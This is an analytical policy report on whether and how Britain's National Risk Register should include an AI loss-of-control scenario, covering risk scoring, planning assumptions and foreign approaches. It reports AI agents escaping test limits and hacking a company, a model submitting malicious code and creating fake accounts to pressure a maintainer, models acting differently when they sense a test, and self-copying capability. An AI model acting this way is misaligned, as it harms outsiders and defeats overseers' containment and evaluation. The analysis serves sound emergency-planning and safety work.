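The route for attacks might suit the evidence better. Researchers can test whether a model can copy itself, whether it tries to, and whether a company's defences would stop it. Those findings correspond roughly to capability, intent and vulnerability. However, officials wrote the test for human attackers, whose plans intelligence agencies can discover. If a criminal deliberately releases the agent, officials can use this route and will probably classify the scenario as a cyber attack. If the same agent escapes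 because of a developer's mistake, they have to use the other route.

A department would also have to propose the scenario. Hargreaves explained that the Cabinet Office asks each department for risks in its own policy area, and no department is clearly responsible for a runaway agent. A department might decide that the subject is already covered, because officials classify AI in general as a chronic risk.

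An emergency abroad is one of the accepted grounds for proposing a new risk, so an advocate for the scenario could cite the recent breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by AI agents. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took far too long to reveal the breach. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a similar major cyber attack (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). The breach makes it easier to argue that AI agents can get into essential systems, but it is weak evidence that copies would survive a determined effort to remove them.

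Under the 2019 rules, the small version would most likely fail the impact test and the large version would go under review for lack of evidence. Officials could decide otherwise, as they did when they accepted Disease X.

### Planning for effects instead of causes

The steering group can leave out so many causes because of the common-consequences argument. A country prepared for the largest plausible version of each shared effect is also prepared for causes nobody thought to list, so a register needs only enough scenarios to cover every important effect at that scale.

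Officials turn this argument into numbers called planning assumptions. For each effect, they rank the scenarios by how much of it each would cause, and plan for the amount caused by the worst one, the "driver risk". Pandemic flu was the driver for deaths in both 2016 and 2019. Hargreaves gave the 2019 figures as 820,000 deaths and 32.8 million casualties. A new scenario with 50,000 deaths would not change the assumption about deaths. It could change the planning assumptions only if it caused more of some other effect than that effect's current driver, or caused an effect that isn't on the list.

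Covid-19 was a hard test of the argument. Hargreaves defended the 2019 assessment on the grounds that a coronavirus pandemic shared the flu scenario's consequences, including deaths and disruption to the NHS and schools. This is fair for hospital beds and mortuaries, but diseases with similar consequences can need different drugs. The government had also stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu, at one point enough to treat 80% of the population, and Tamiflu doesn't work against the coronavirus.

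The 2019 guidance partly allowed for this. Risks in the red part of the matrix, where likelihood and impact are both high, were likely to need their own plan. Risks with limited or moderate impact could rely on generic planning. Officials had to judge risks with a significant impact but a lower likelihood case by case, and an AI loss of control would probably fall into that group.

### What responders to an agent incident would lack

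The common-consequences argument works well for most local responders, because an incident involving AI agents would require little new from them. A hospital that loses its computers has to switch to paper, postpone operations and divert ambulances, whatever the cause. The cause also makes no difference to what a council has to do when it loses its phone lines.

The people trying to end the incident would be worse off. Plans for cyber attacks come closest to what they need, because they cover isolating networks, removing intruders and restoring data from backups. There is also precedent for programs that spread by themselves. In 2017 one called WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England before a researcher found that registering a particular web address stopped it from spreading. WannaCry could not respond to that discovery, but a capable AI agent might notice that one method had stopped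 working and try another, as a skilled human intruder would, and it could do so in many places at once.

Responders would need the developer's help within hours to recognise the copies and predict what they would do next. The delay in the Medicare case shows the risk of relying on a company to volunteer such information. Responders would also need cloud companies to stop running the copies, including on servers in countries where British emergency powers do not apply. Finally, they would need a way to tell when the incident was over, because one surviving copy could restart it.

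Plans for power cuts and pandemics contribute less. After a power cut, everyone wants the electricity back, but in an agent incident somebody might have to decide whether the agent is more dangerous than switching off a data centre that hospitals use. Pandemic planners know how to trace infections and work with other countries, but they usually have days or weeks to find each chain of transmission, and infected people don't try to deceive them.

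All this could arguably go in a longer chapter of the cyber plan, since fast access to developers and cloud companies would also help against a human attacker. That may be the neatest answer, and officials have done something similar with disease. They used to keep separate scenarios for pandemic flu and emerging infections, with very different death tolls, but by 2022 they had a pandemic scenario that covered any novel pathogen. A digital scenario could likewise cover any software that spreads through essential systems and resists removal, whether a state, a criminal or nobody in particular is behind it.

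But someone has to write that chapter, and departments plan mainly from the scenarios they are given. If every entry on digital risks ends when engineers find the fault or expel the intruder, planners have no reason to ask who could order a data centre to close.

The steering group's first question is whether the consequences are unique. Read strictly, this could still keep the agent out, because a bank that can't process payments looks the same whatever caused the failure. Since 2022 there has been a better argument for including it. According to the Lessons Digest, officials may use several scenarios for one risk where both the impacts and the response requirements would differ. The need for a different response is the strongest reason to write a separate scenario for AI agents.

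### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026 the government accepted much of this argument. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the other major incidents governments are designed to respond to, and that dealing with one would take new expertise and capabilities. If that is right, existing plans for common consequences are not enough.

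The announced work is at an early stage. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. They will also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. The government will extend two pilots in which AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems. Extending the pilots is the most concrete of these measures, but it would help mainly by making break-ins harder and would do little to stop an agent already inside a system.

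None of these measures adds a scenario to the register, though near-miss reports could supply the evidence now missing for the self-copying agent scenario. Suppose organisations reported 20 cases a year in which an agent got past some of its controls before engineers stopped it. If 1 in 10,000 such cases would have turned into the large version of the scenario, the chance of that version would be 1 in 500 a year, or 200 times the old floor of 1 in 100,000. The reports would establish the number of cases, but the 1 in 10,000 would remain a judgement. Even so, to exclude the scenario as too unlikely, an official would have to argue that fewer than 1 in 2 million near misses would turn into the large version, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that claim.

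The government is also trying a method that depends less on likelihood. In July 2025 it reported that it had begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot in which assessors consider both the impact of a broader range of scenarios and how well the country could respond to them. Officials could use this method to identify which capabilities the country lacks for responding to the self-copying agent, even if they could not agree on its probability.

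## AI as an acute or a chronic risk

A department that doesn't want to write a scenario about AI agents can reply that the government already covers AI as a chronic risk. Whether that is a good reply depends on what "chronic risk" means. British officials use *acute risk* for a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A *chronic risk* is a continuing challenge that gradually erodes the economy, national security or way of life. Acute risks go into the National Risk Register and chronic risks into the Chronic Risks Analysis, which officials compile by a different method.

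### Why Britain separates them

The 2020 register contained both acute and chronic risks. Officials left chronic risks out of the classified assessment of 2022, and the public edition of 2023 also omitted them. The new rule removed even a risk as large as serious and organised crime, which the Cabinet Office estimated to cost the UK at least £37 billion a year.

One reason for separating acute from chronic risks was that different people have to act on them. Responding to a flood takes forecasters, boats and rescue teams that are ready before the rain starts, while adapting to an ageing population takes decades of changes to pensions, housing and social care, which an emergency planner in a county council can't make. The Cabinet Office said in 2023 that it wanted the register to be as usable as possible for people who plan for emergencies.

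Chronic risks were also hard to score. A likelihood score gives the chance that a scenario will happen at least once in the next two or five years. Climate change is already happening, so its chance is 100% and planners learn nothing from the score. Its impact is just as hard to score, because the total harm keeps growing as the period counted gets longer. The UK government argues more briefly that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes probabilistic assessment less effective.

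The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science therefore developed a new method. For each chronic risk, they reviewed the literature and asked officials and academics to challenge the findings. They explored how the risk might develop by using existing government scenarios or holding workshops to produce new ideas. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. The assessments describe the evidence, some vulnerabilities, examples of mitigation and possible futures, but they don't place the risks on a matrix.

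The analysis includes an exercise for organisations that works very differently from a reasonable worst case. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It then takes the most challenging scenario and traces the consequences over 20 years or more. In the government's own example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and firms can't hire enough specialists to defend themselves. The instructions recommend starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. By contrast, people writing a reasonable worst case have to start by rejecting improbable versions, because somebody may buy equipment based on the result.

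### Floods, resistant infections and AI

The distinction between acute and chronic risks works best for climate change and flooding. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050. The chronic assessment covers that trend, while individual floods are covered by the flood entries. Little is left out, because the most familiar sudden harms from a warming climate, including heatwaves, droughts, storms and wildfires, also have their own entries.

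The Cabinet Office estimated in 2023 that antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them, causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. A single event that killed more than 1,000 people would get the highest impact score for deaths. Resistance kills more than seven times that many people every year, but it doesn't appear on the matrix because the deaths are spread across hospitals and months. It could also make a pandemic worse, because patients weakened by a virus could die of bacterial infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Chronic risks can therefore make emergencies more severe, or more likely, as climate change does with floods.

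AI can do both, since it makes cyber attacks easier to launch and faster. The chronic label fits this part of the problem reasonably well, except for the pace of change. Each band on the register's likelihood scale covers chances about five times as high as the band below. An event that becomes 3% more likely every year takes about 54 years to become five times as likely, while one whose chance doubles every year takes 2.3 years. Nobody has a good measurement of how fast AI-assisted attacks are becoming more likely, but if their chance is close to doubling every year, an analysis that officials publish once in a parliament will be out of date for most of the time before the next one.

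The analogy with climate change also fails because AI can itself be the emergency. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked what it implied for Britain's safety rules. The incident was not a national emergency, but a much larger one of the same kind would also begin on a particular day and need a response within hours, which would make it an acute risk by the government's own definition.

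### AI in the documents from 2023 to 2025

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023, in a brief mention within the passage explaining why the register no longer covered chronic risks. The Cabinet Office called AI a risk "being examined" and wrote that its implications spanned both chronic and acute risks. Tech Monitor reported AI's addition to the register along with complaints that ministers did not know how to respond to the dangers.

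The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (January 2025) repeated the phrase "being examined", although a table on the next page already listed "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among 26 chronic risks. The analysis behind the table was classified until July 2025, when the government published it with 25 of the 26 assessments. It withheld the assessment of end-to-end encryption because encryption's effects were under review.

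The four-page AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials wrote that AI could bring large economic benefits, but that rapid progress might outpace safety measures, enable misuse and disrupt society. They also described harms that were already visible: models trained on biased data make unfair decisions, attackers can corrupt training data, and criminals use AI to commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse.

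The entry also covers slower economic effects. If businesses automate enough office work, fewer people will have jobs and income tax receipts will fall. Repetitive jobs in finance and insurance are especially exposed. In the short term, officials expected that AI-written disinformation would increase mistrust and that openly available models would help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs would disappear, and they thought an arms race might make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. They listed mitigations including the AI Security Institute and a new research laboratory for AI security.

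A diagram at the end links AI to five other chronic risks and two acute ones: cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In both acute cases, the danger is that a person uses AI as a weapon. The entry describes AI mainly as a tool that people use well or badly, and it does not mention loss of control. The method may explain this. People asked to describe a gradual trend will tend to leave out a sudden failure, and people asked for a well-evidenced emergency will leave it out because it has hardly happened yet.

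### The February 2026 answer and the other register

In February 2026, Dan Jarvis answered the question about loss-of-control scenarios on behalf of the Cabinet Office and pointed to three documents. Two of them, the 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis, don't discuss the subject. Jarvis said the third, an AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" to the UK and included loss-of-control scenarios.

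Public knowledge of that register comes mostly from short parliamentary answers. The department created it in 2023 and gave it to a new team, the Central AI Risk Function. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the department, described the team in September 2024 as a group of policymakers and AI experts. The team assesses the risks and finds an owner for each one elsewhere in government. According to the House of Lords Library, it also works with the AI Security Institute to reduce AI risks, including loss of control.

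Ministers once planned to be more open about the register. In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, a minister in the previous government, told MPs that it recorded the likelihood and impact of each risk, and that a call for evidence on its contents would begin that spring. In a reply to a follow-up question about how many risks it listed, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government gave no number but promised that publication would start that spring. Two years later, Jarvis still described the contents only in general terms.

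Bhatti's description fits poorly with the official reason for keeping AI off the national matrix. If the technology department still scored every risk in its register, someone in government had estimated the likelihood and impact of a loss of control, while the Chronic Risks Analysis said that such scoring doesn't suit chronic risks well. Both positions are defensible if the department scored specific scenarios and the analysis was about AI in general, but then the specific scenarios could, in principle, go through the national process too. The estimates may be very rough, and outsiders can't judge them without seeing them.

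The government has since broken up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), issued on 22 July, moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and spread the department's other work across Whitehall. It does not mention the AI risk register. The Cabinet Office already coordinates the national assessment, so after the move it can no longer excuse inaction by saying that expertise on advanced AI belongs to another department.

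### What the July 2026 edition added

Eight days before that reorganisation, the government published the register with seven new risks. The UK government's guide lists them as cyber attacks on water and on data infrastructure, digital resilience failure, interference in democracy, disruption to data infrastructure, accidents that damage the country's main gas pipelines, and serious disruption to criminal justice.

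The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the press release for the new edition, also mentions cyber attacks on police systems. This is probably another description of the criminal justice entry, since counting it separately would make eight additions. The register grew from 89 risks in 2025 to 95, which matches seven additions and one removal. Officials removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because the country now relies on them less.

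At least four of the seven are digital, and the Cabinet Office linked the new cyber attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. None of the seven is about AI itself. Officials treated AI as something that changes the likelihood or severity of other risks, and said they would keep monitoring its effects across the register. They scored both the digital resilience failure and the disruption to data infrastructure at the second-highest level of impact, with a 5–25% chance over the assessment period, which puts them in the same box of the matrix as severe space weather.

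By March 2026, risk owners already had to show how chronic risks such as AI feed into their own entries. Jarvis (2026) described this rule to Parliament that month in *National Security*, adding that officials are encouraged to look for risks that might occur together. The rule should work well for cyber attacks. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Malicious risks are also assessed over two years, so the owners of the relevant entries can use the warning directly when they next revise their scores. They would still have to judge how many such attacks would be as bad as the reasonable worst case.

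The rule is less useful for emergencies that lack an entry. The owner of the water entry must ask how AI could make an attack on water companies worse, but nobody has to ask whether AI could cause an emergency that isn't on the list. This gap rarely matters for climate change because the emergencies it causes were familiar long before anyone assessed the trend; people had been planning for floods, for example, for centuries.

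### Should AI have an acute entry of its own?

The register entry itself has received little public debate apart from the parliamentary question that Jarvis answered. Most other arguments are about whether Britain should prepare for AI emergencies at all, and relate to the register only indirectly.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, made one of them in October 2025. He said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm that autonomous systems might do if they evaded human control. The House of Lords Library described his warning in a briefing for a debate in January 2026, along with a government-commissioned report by RAND Europe, a research institute. RAND Europe recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers have plans for escalating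 an incident and measures for containing it rapidly. A register entry would need much the same material for its scenario and its section on response capabilities.

The government has since moved closer to this view. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that serious incidents involving agents were a growing risk, and that the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. This is close to the definition of an acute risk. If the danger needs its own incident response plan, as the October 2026 measures imply, it seems that planners should also have a scenario to work from.

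MPs have proposed regulation more than planning. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The gaps it identified included the lack of mandatory incident reporting, enforceable containment and a power to stop dangerous systems. A register entry would not create that power, but it would oblige somebody to work out who would use it in an out-of-hours emergency.

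The main objection is the lack of evidence about likelihood. The House of Lords Library reported that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. In January 2026 it wrote that experts agreed existing systems were incapable of doing so. That statement looks dated after the Hugging Face incident, though the incident is little help to planners in estimating the chance of a national emergency. The register can also include a risk whose likelihood is uncertain. It shows uncertainty as lines extending from each dot on the matrix, and the lines for an AI entry could be very long.

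A better objection is that AI isn't an event, but this is a reason to write a narrow entry rather than none. An entry called "artificial intelligence" would have to cover deepfake fraud, engineered viruses and runaway agents, which have little in common beyond the technology, and it would be of little use to a hospital. For cyber attacks, officials have written separate scenarios for gas, transport, health care and now water.

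Critics could also say that regulation and testing are the main ways to prevent a loss of control, and that these belong to long-term policy. This is true, but the same applies to reservoir safety. Engineers inspect dams to stop them from failing, and the register still includes dam collapse because inspections sometimes miss faults.

The drawback of a separate entry is that the owners of the cyber and pandemic risks might conclude that AI was no longer their responsibility. The rule on chronic risks limits this danger as long as officials enforce it. The best arrangement is probably to keep AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis for its slow effects, keep it as a factor in existing entries, and add one acute scenario for AI agents that disrupt essential services and resist attempts to stop them.

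### How other governments do it

Other governments divide the subject differently, and several do not use a worst case in the British sense. In its 2020 national analysis, Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection described each hazard at three levels (significant, major and extreme) and used the major level to compare risks. A Swiss author could therefore describe a small AI agent incident and a very large one side by side, without having to decide which AI scenario is the worst plausible one. The 2020 analysis covered 44 hazards, including cyber attacks but not AI.

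In 2022 the Netherlands published a government-wide risk analysis prepared by a network of research institutes, and the government used the results in its 2023 security strategy. The analysts wrote serious but conceivable scenarios, sometimes several for one threat, and scored each against a set of national interests that included social and political stability. They treated AI mainly as a technology that alters other threats. The Dutch scoring might suit AI better than a scale dominated by deaths, because an AI incident could do severe political damage without killing many people.

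Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection prefers very specific events. One scenario in its 2019 collection is a rockslide from Åknes, an unstable mountainside above a fjord, where geologists monitor the rock's movement. The events are severe, though not the worst imaginable, and the analysts state how uncertain they are about each result. None of the scenarios involves a loss of control over AI. To write one in the Norwegian style, an author would have to name the kind of system, the place where it escaped and the services it reached. Experts could challenge such a scenario more easily than a general warning.

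The European Union has mostly kept AI risk and emergency planning apart. Its member states assess disaster risks by their own methods and send summaries to the European Commission. In its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the Commission promised a comprehensive EU-wide assessment of risks and threats by the end of 2026. It addresses loss of control separately, in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks. The code doesn't cover what hospitals or electricity companies should prepare for.

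The United States has gone furthest in naming AI as a catastrophic risk. A 2022 law required the government to assess threats that could set back human civilisation, with estimates covering the next 30 years. RAND carried out the assessment, and its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe itself and whether it could make the other dangers worse. It did not limit each risk to a reasonable worst case, because the law covered outcomes that British assessors would probably exclude as too extreme.

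A separate American project is closer to the British register. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to produce a National Risk Register within 240 days, by November 2025, identifying and quantifying "natural and malign" risks to national infrastructure. An AI agent that escapes because of a developer's mistake is neither natural nor malign, so officials who read the order literally would leave it out, whereas British officials have a category for accidents.

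When Australia published its first National Climate Risk Assessment in September 2025, it had no national risk assessment covering all hazards. It had studied the best-known chronic risk in detail before it had a common list of emergencies, so there was no register to which anyone could propose adding an AI incident for comparison with a cyclone or a pandemic.

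## Scoring the likelihood of events without precedent

If the British government wrote an acute entry for AI agents, the risk owner would have to score the scenario's likelihood from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of probabilities over the assessment period: 1 is under 0.2%, 2 is 0.2–1%, 3 is 1–5%, 4 is 5–25% and 5 is over 25%. The top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely, as the UK Government explained in 2025.

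### Two routes to a score

For accidents and natural hazards, risk owners use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance of an event over five years. For example, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reports that officials put the chance of severe space weather at 5–25%. Scientists can count past solar storms in records going back to the nineteenth century.

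For attacks, risk owners look only two years ahead, because malicious threats change faster than other risks. They assess the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, then express the likelihood as a percentage. The public register doesn't explain how they combine the three factors.

Intelligence analysts usually state probabilities in words, and people interpret the same words differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British analysts now use a fixed scale called the probability yardstick, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies it to every judgement it makes. The table gives the scale and the register score each phrase implies.

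| Phrase | Chance | Register score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 5 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 5 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 5 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 4 |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 3, 2 or 1 |

The yardstick has five phrases for the register's top likelihood band but only one for the bottom three, so an attack that an analyst calls a "remote chance" could score 1, 2 or 3. The register also excludes "highly unlikely" variants from its worst cases, yet an event that an intelligence analyst calls highly unlikely would get the second-highest score. Officials must therefore mean something much rarer by the phrase when they define the worst case.

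Risk owners also rate their confidence in each score. According to the Cabinet Office, the rating depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the score. The resulting range can be wide even for a familiar danger. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the 2026 register puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to over 25%, which covers three of the five bands, although assessors could draw on the CrowdStrike outage as a precedent.

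### The same danger as an accident and as an attack

The Cabinet Office describes the scores for attacks as comparable with those for other risks, and both appear on the same matrix. The percentages are comparable, but they cover different lengths of time.

Consider an event with a constant yearly rate and a 10% chance of happening over five years. The chance that it doesn't happen in five years is 0.9, so the chance that it doesn't happen in two is 0.9 to the power 2/5, or about 0.959. That leaves a 4.1% chance that it happens within two years. The same event therefore scores 4 as an accident, assessed over five years, and 3 as an attack, assessed over two.

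The next table restates the bands for attacks as five-year chances, again at a constant rate.

| Score | Accident or natural hazard, over five years | Attack, restated over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 51% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.5% |

Any risk that falls between the two sets of boundaries scores one point lower if officials classify it as malicious. Two years is still a sensible horizon for judging what a hostile state will do, because nobody knows enough to support a five-year estimate. But readers who compare a cyber attack with a flood on the matrix will underrate the cyber attack unless they convert both likelihoods to the same period.

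### Which route fits a loss of control

A loss of control has no human attacker, so the risk's owner would have to score it from data and modelling, and there is very little data. If an event has not happened in *n* years of observation and its rate is constant, we can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* a year, with 95% confidence. Companies have used capable AI agents widely for perhaps two years. Two years without a national emergency rule out only rates above 1.5 emergencies a year, which is higher than anyone expected. The owner would need about 7,500 years without an emergency to justify a likelihood score of 1 from the record alone.

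Modelling looks more promising. Reactor meltdowns have happened only a few times, so engineers estimate their likelihood from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. This works best when the failures are independent or engineers know how they are linked. Neither condition holds for an AI agent that tries another way round whenever a safeguard stops it, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates could make the system seem much safer than it is.

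The route for attacks handles this better, because it assumes an opponent who adapts. Instead of a human attacker's intent, AI researchers measure *propensity*, meaning how often a system does something harmful in given circumstances. Propensity is in one way easier to study than intent, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times. However, a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

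The best choice is probably to keep the non-malicious label but score the three components used for attacks and look two years ahead. The UK government uses the shorter period for malicious threats because they change quickly, and AI risks do too, whether or not anyone means harm. The entry should also give a five-year figure so that readers can compare the risk with floods and power cuts.

The resulting score is still imprecise. Suppose the owner multiplies three estimates: how often agents try to escape control, how often they succeed, and how often nobody can contain them afterwards. Each likelihood band is about five times higher than the one below it, so if all three estimates are too low by a factor of five, the score can be three bands too low.

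### When the yearly rate is rising

The conversion between periods assumed a constant rate, which is a poor assumption for any danger that depends on AI capability. The table shows the results for a danger with a current rate of 0.3% a year, with the score in brackets.

| Yearly rate | Chance over two years | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.6% (2) | 1.5% (3) |
| Doubles every year | 1.3% (3) | 12.6% (4) |
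| Doubles every eight months | 2.0% (3) | 40.5% (5) |

Over two years the three assumptions lead to similar answers, but over five they lead to three different scores. When the rate doubles every year, more than half of the accumulated risk falls in the fifth year, which forecasters know least about. The two-year score also goes out of date quickly, and in the bottom row it would rise from 3 to 4 after about 11 months.

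The eight-month figure is the pace at which AI's ability to carry out cyber tasks was growing in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. There is no good reason to think the chance of a disaster grows at exactly that pace. Defenders use AI too, and small gains in capability might make no difference for years until one makes a large difference. The row is there to show how much depends on how fast the chance of a disaster grows, which nobody has measured.

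Official statements about AI and cyber attacks changed within weeks in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, the journalist Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. His *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reported that officials still saw no such rise on 3 November. On 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). A week later, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

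Risk owners can revise the July scores at any time, but only once the evidence reaches them. According to the NCSC's later account, attacks had begun to rise about two months before officials said they had not seen a rise.

### What capability tests can measure

The best public evidence on capability comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of the cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, and by late 2025 they completed half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to finish tasks that usually need a human with more than ten years' experience. In early 2023 models could handle cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could handle tasks that would take an expert over an hour.

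Some tests bear directly on loss of control. Between 2023 and 2025, AI systems' success rate on simplified versions of the steps they would need to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60%. The institute had no evidence at that time of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

These results can raise or lower the capability part of a score, but the institute warns that they are not a forecast. A test measures what a model can do when researchers ask it to, usually in an environment they built. It doesn't measure how many people will ask for the same thing outside the test, or whether a company's security staff would notice. The institute says it may underestimate what the models can do, because better supporting software can improve a model's performance after release.

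The tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The institute can no longer use that exercise to measure how much better the next models are, so a risk owner would know that capability had passed a certain level, but not by how much.

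### A model's conduct in a cyber test

Evidence on propensity is newer. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a cyber test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found that no harm resulted.

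In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in which its researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested.

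This shows a risk owner that a leading model can attack an outsider whom nobody asked it to attack, and that knowing the action is harmful may not prevent it. Replaying the incident also gives a frequency, but only for one scenario with the safeguards off, and nobody knows how much ordinary use resembles that scenario. The lower frequencies for newer models are hard to interpret because some of the improvement might come from the models recognising the test.

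If a model behaved well in every one of 1,000 replays, researchers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar sessions a year could still produce 3,000 attacks. Most would presumably fail or do little damage, but the owner also has to estimate the share that wouldn't.

The institute's incident was one of several that summer. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents are evidence about the vulnerability of the targets more than about AI, because an agent doesn't need extraordinary skill to get into a poorly defended system.

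### 153 novices in a laboratory

A risk owner assessing biological attacks wants to know whether AI lets people do laboratory work that they couldn't do before. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or ordinary internet searches on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

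The trial is better evidence than a written exam because the participants had to handle cells and equipment. Models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in the institute's tests, but good advice evidently wasn't enough for these novices.

But only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So the models of mid-2025 probably did not give novices a very large benefit, but they may have given a moderate one. The result is not evidence about trained biologists, who are the more worrying attackers, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. A risk owner could reasonably use it to justify not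 raising the score for attacks by amateurs in 2025, but not to justify holding the score down today.

### The November warning about infrastructure

In a warning of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely", or 80–90%, that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. This warning comes closest to the form the register needs, because it has an event, a deadline and a phrase from the yardstick.

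Its judgements combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders probably can't see all the evidence behind them. They also map well onto the three components. The agency thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want (intent) but highly likely to increase their speed and scale (capability). It named China as probably the best equipped to attack infrastructure with AI.

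There is more disagreement about vulnerability, even inside the agency. In September one of its chief technology officers argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. In November the agency concluded in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who control the systems under attack. Both could be right if attackers lead for the next few years and defenders catch up later. A two-year score would then depend almost entirely on the officer's claim.

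An 80–90% chance would put the event in the top band, but it is much milder than a reasonable worst case, because a ransomware attack on one small water company would make the forecast true. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that the agency had classed 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. At that rate there would be 160 in two years. If one in 1,000 such incidents became as bad as the worst case, the two-year chance would be about 15%, a score of 4. If one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 1.6%, a score of 3. The warning is about how often attackers will use AI and contains no estimate of how many incidents would become that bad.

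A year earlier, the NCSC had counted 204 nationally significant incidents, so the number fell by more than half while AI was getting much better at hacking. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, or defenders may have improved. Either way, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable AI immediately leads to more serious attacks.

### How well experts have forecast AI

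When data are lacking, a risk owner has to ask people how likely an event is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has compared AI specialists with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events in many fields.

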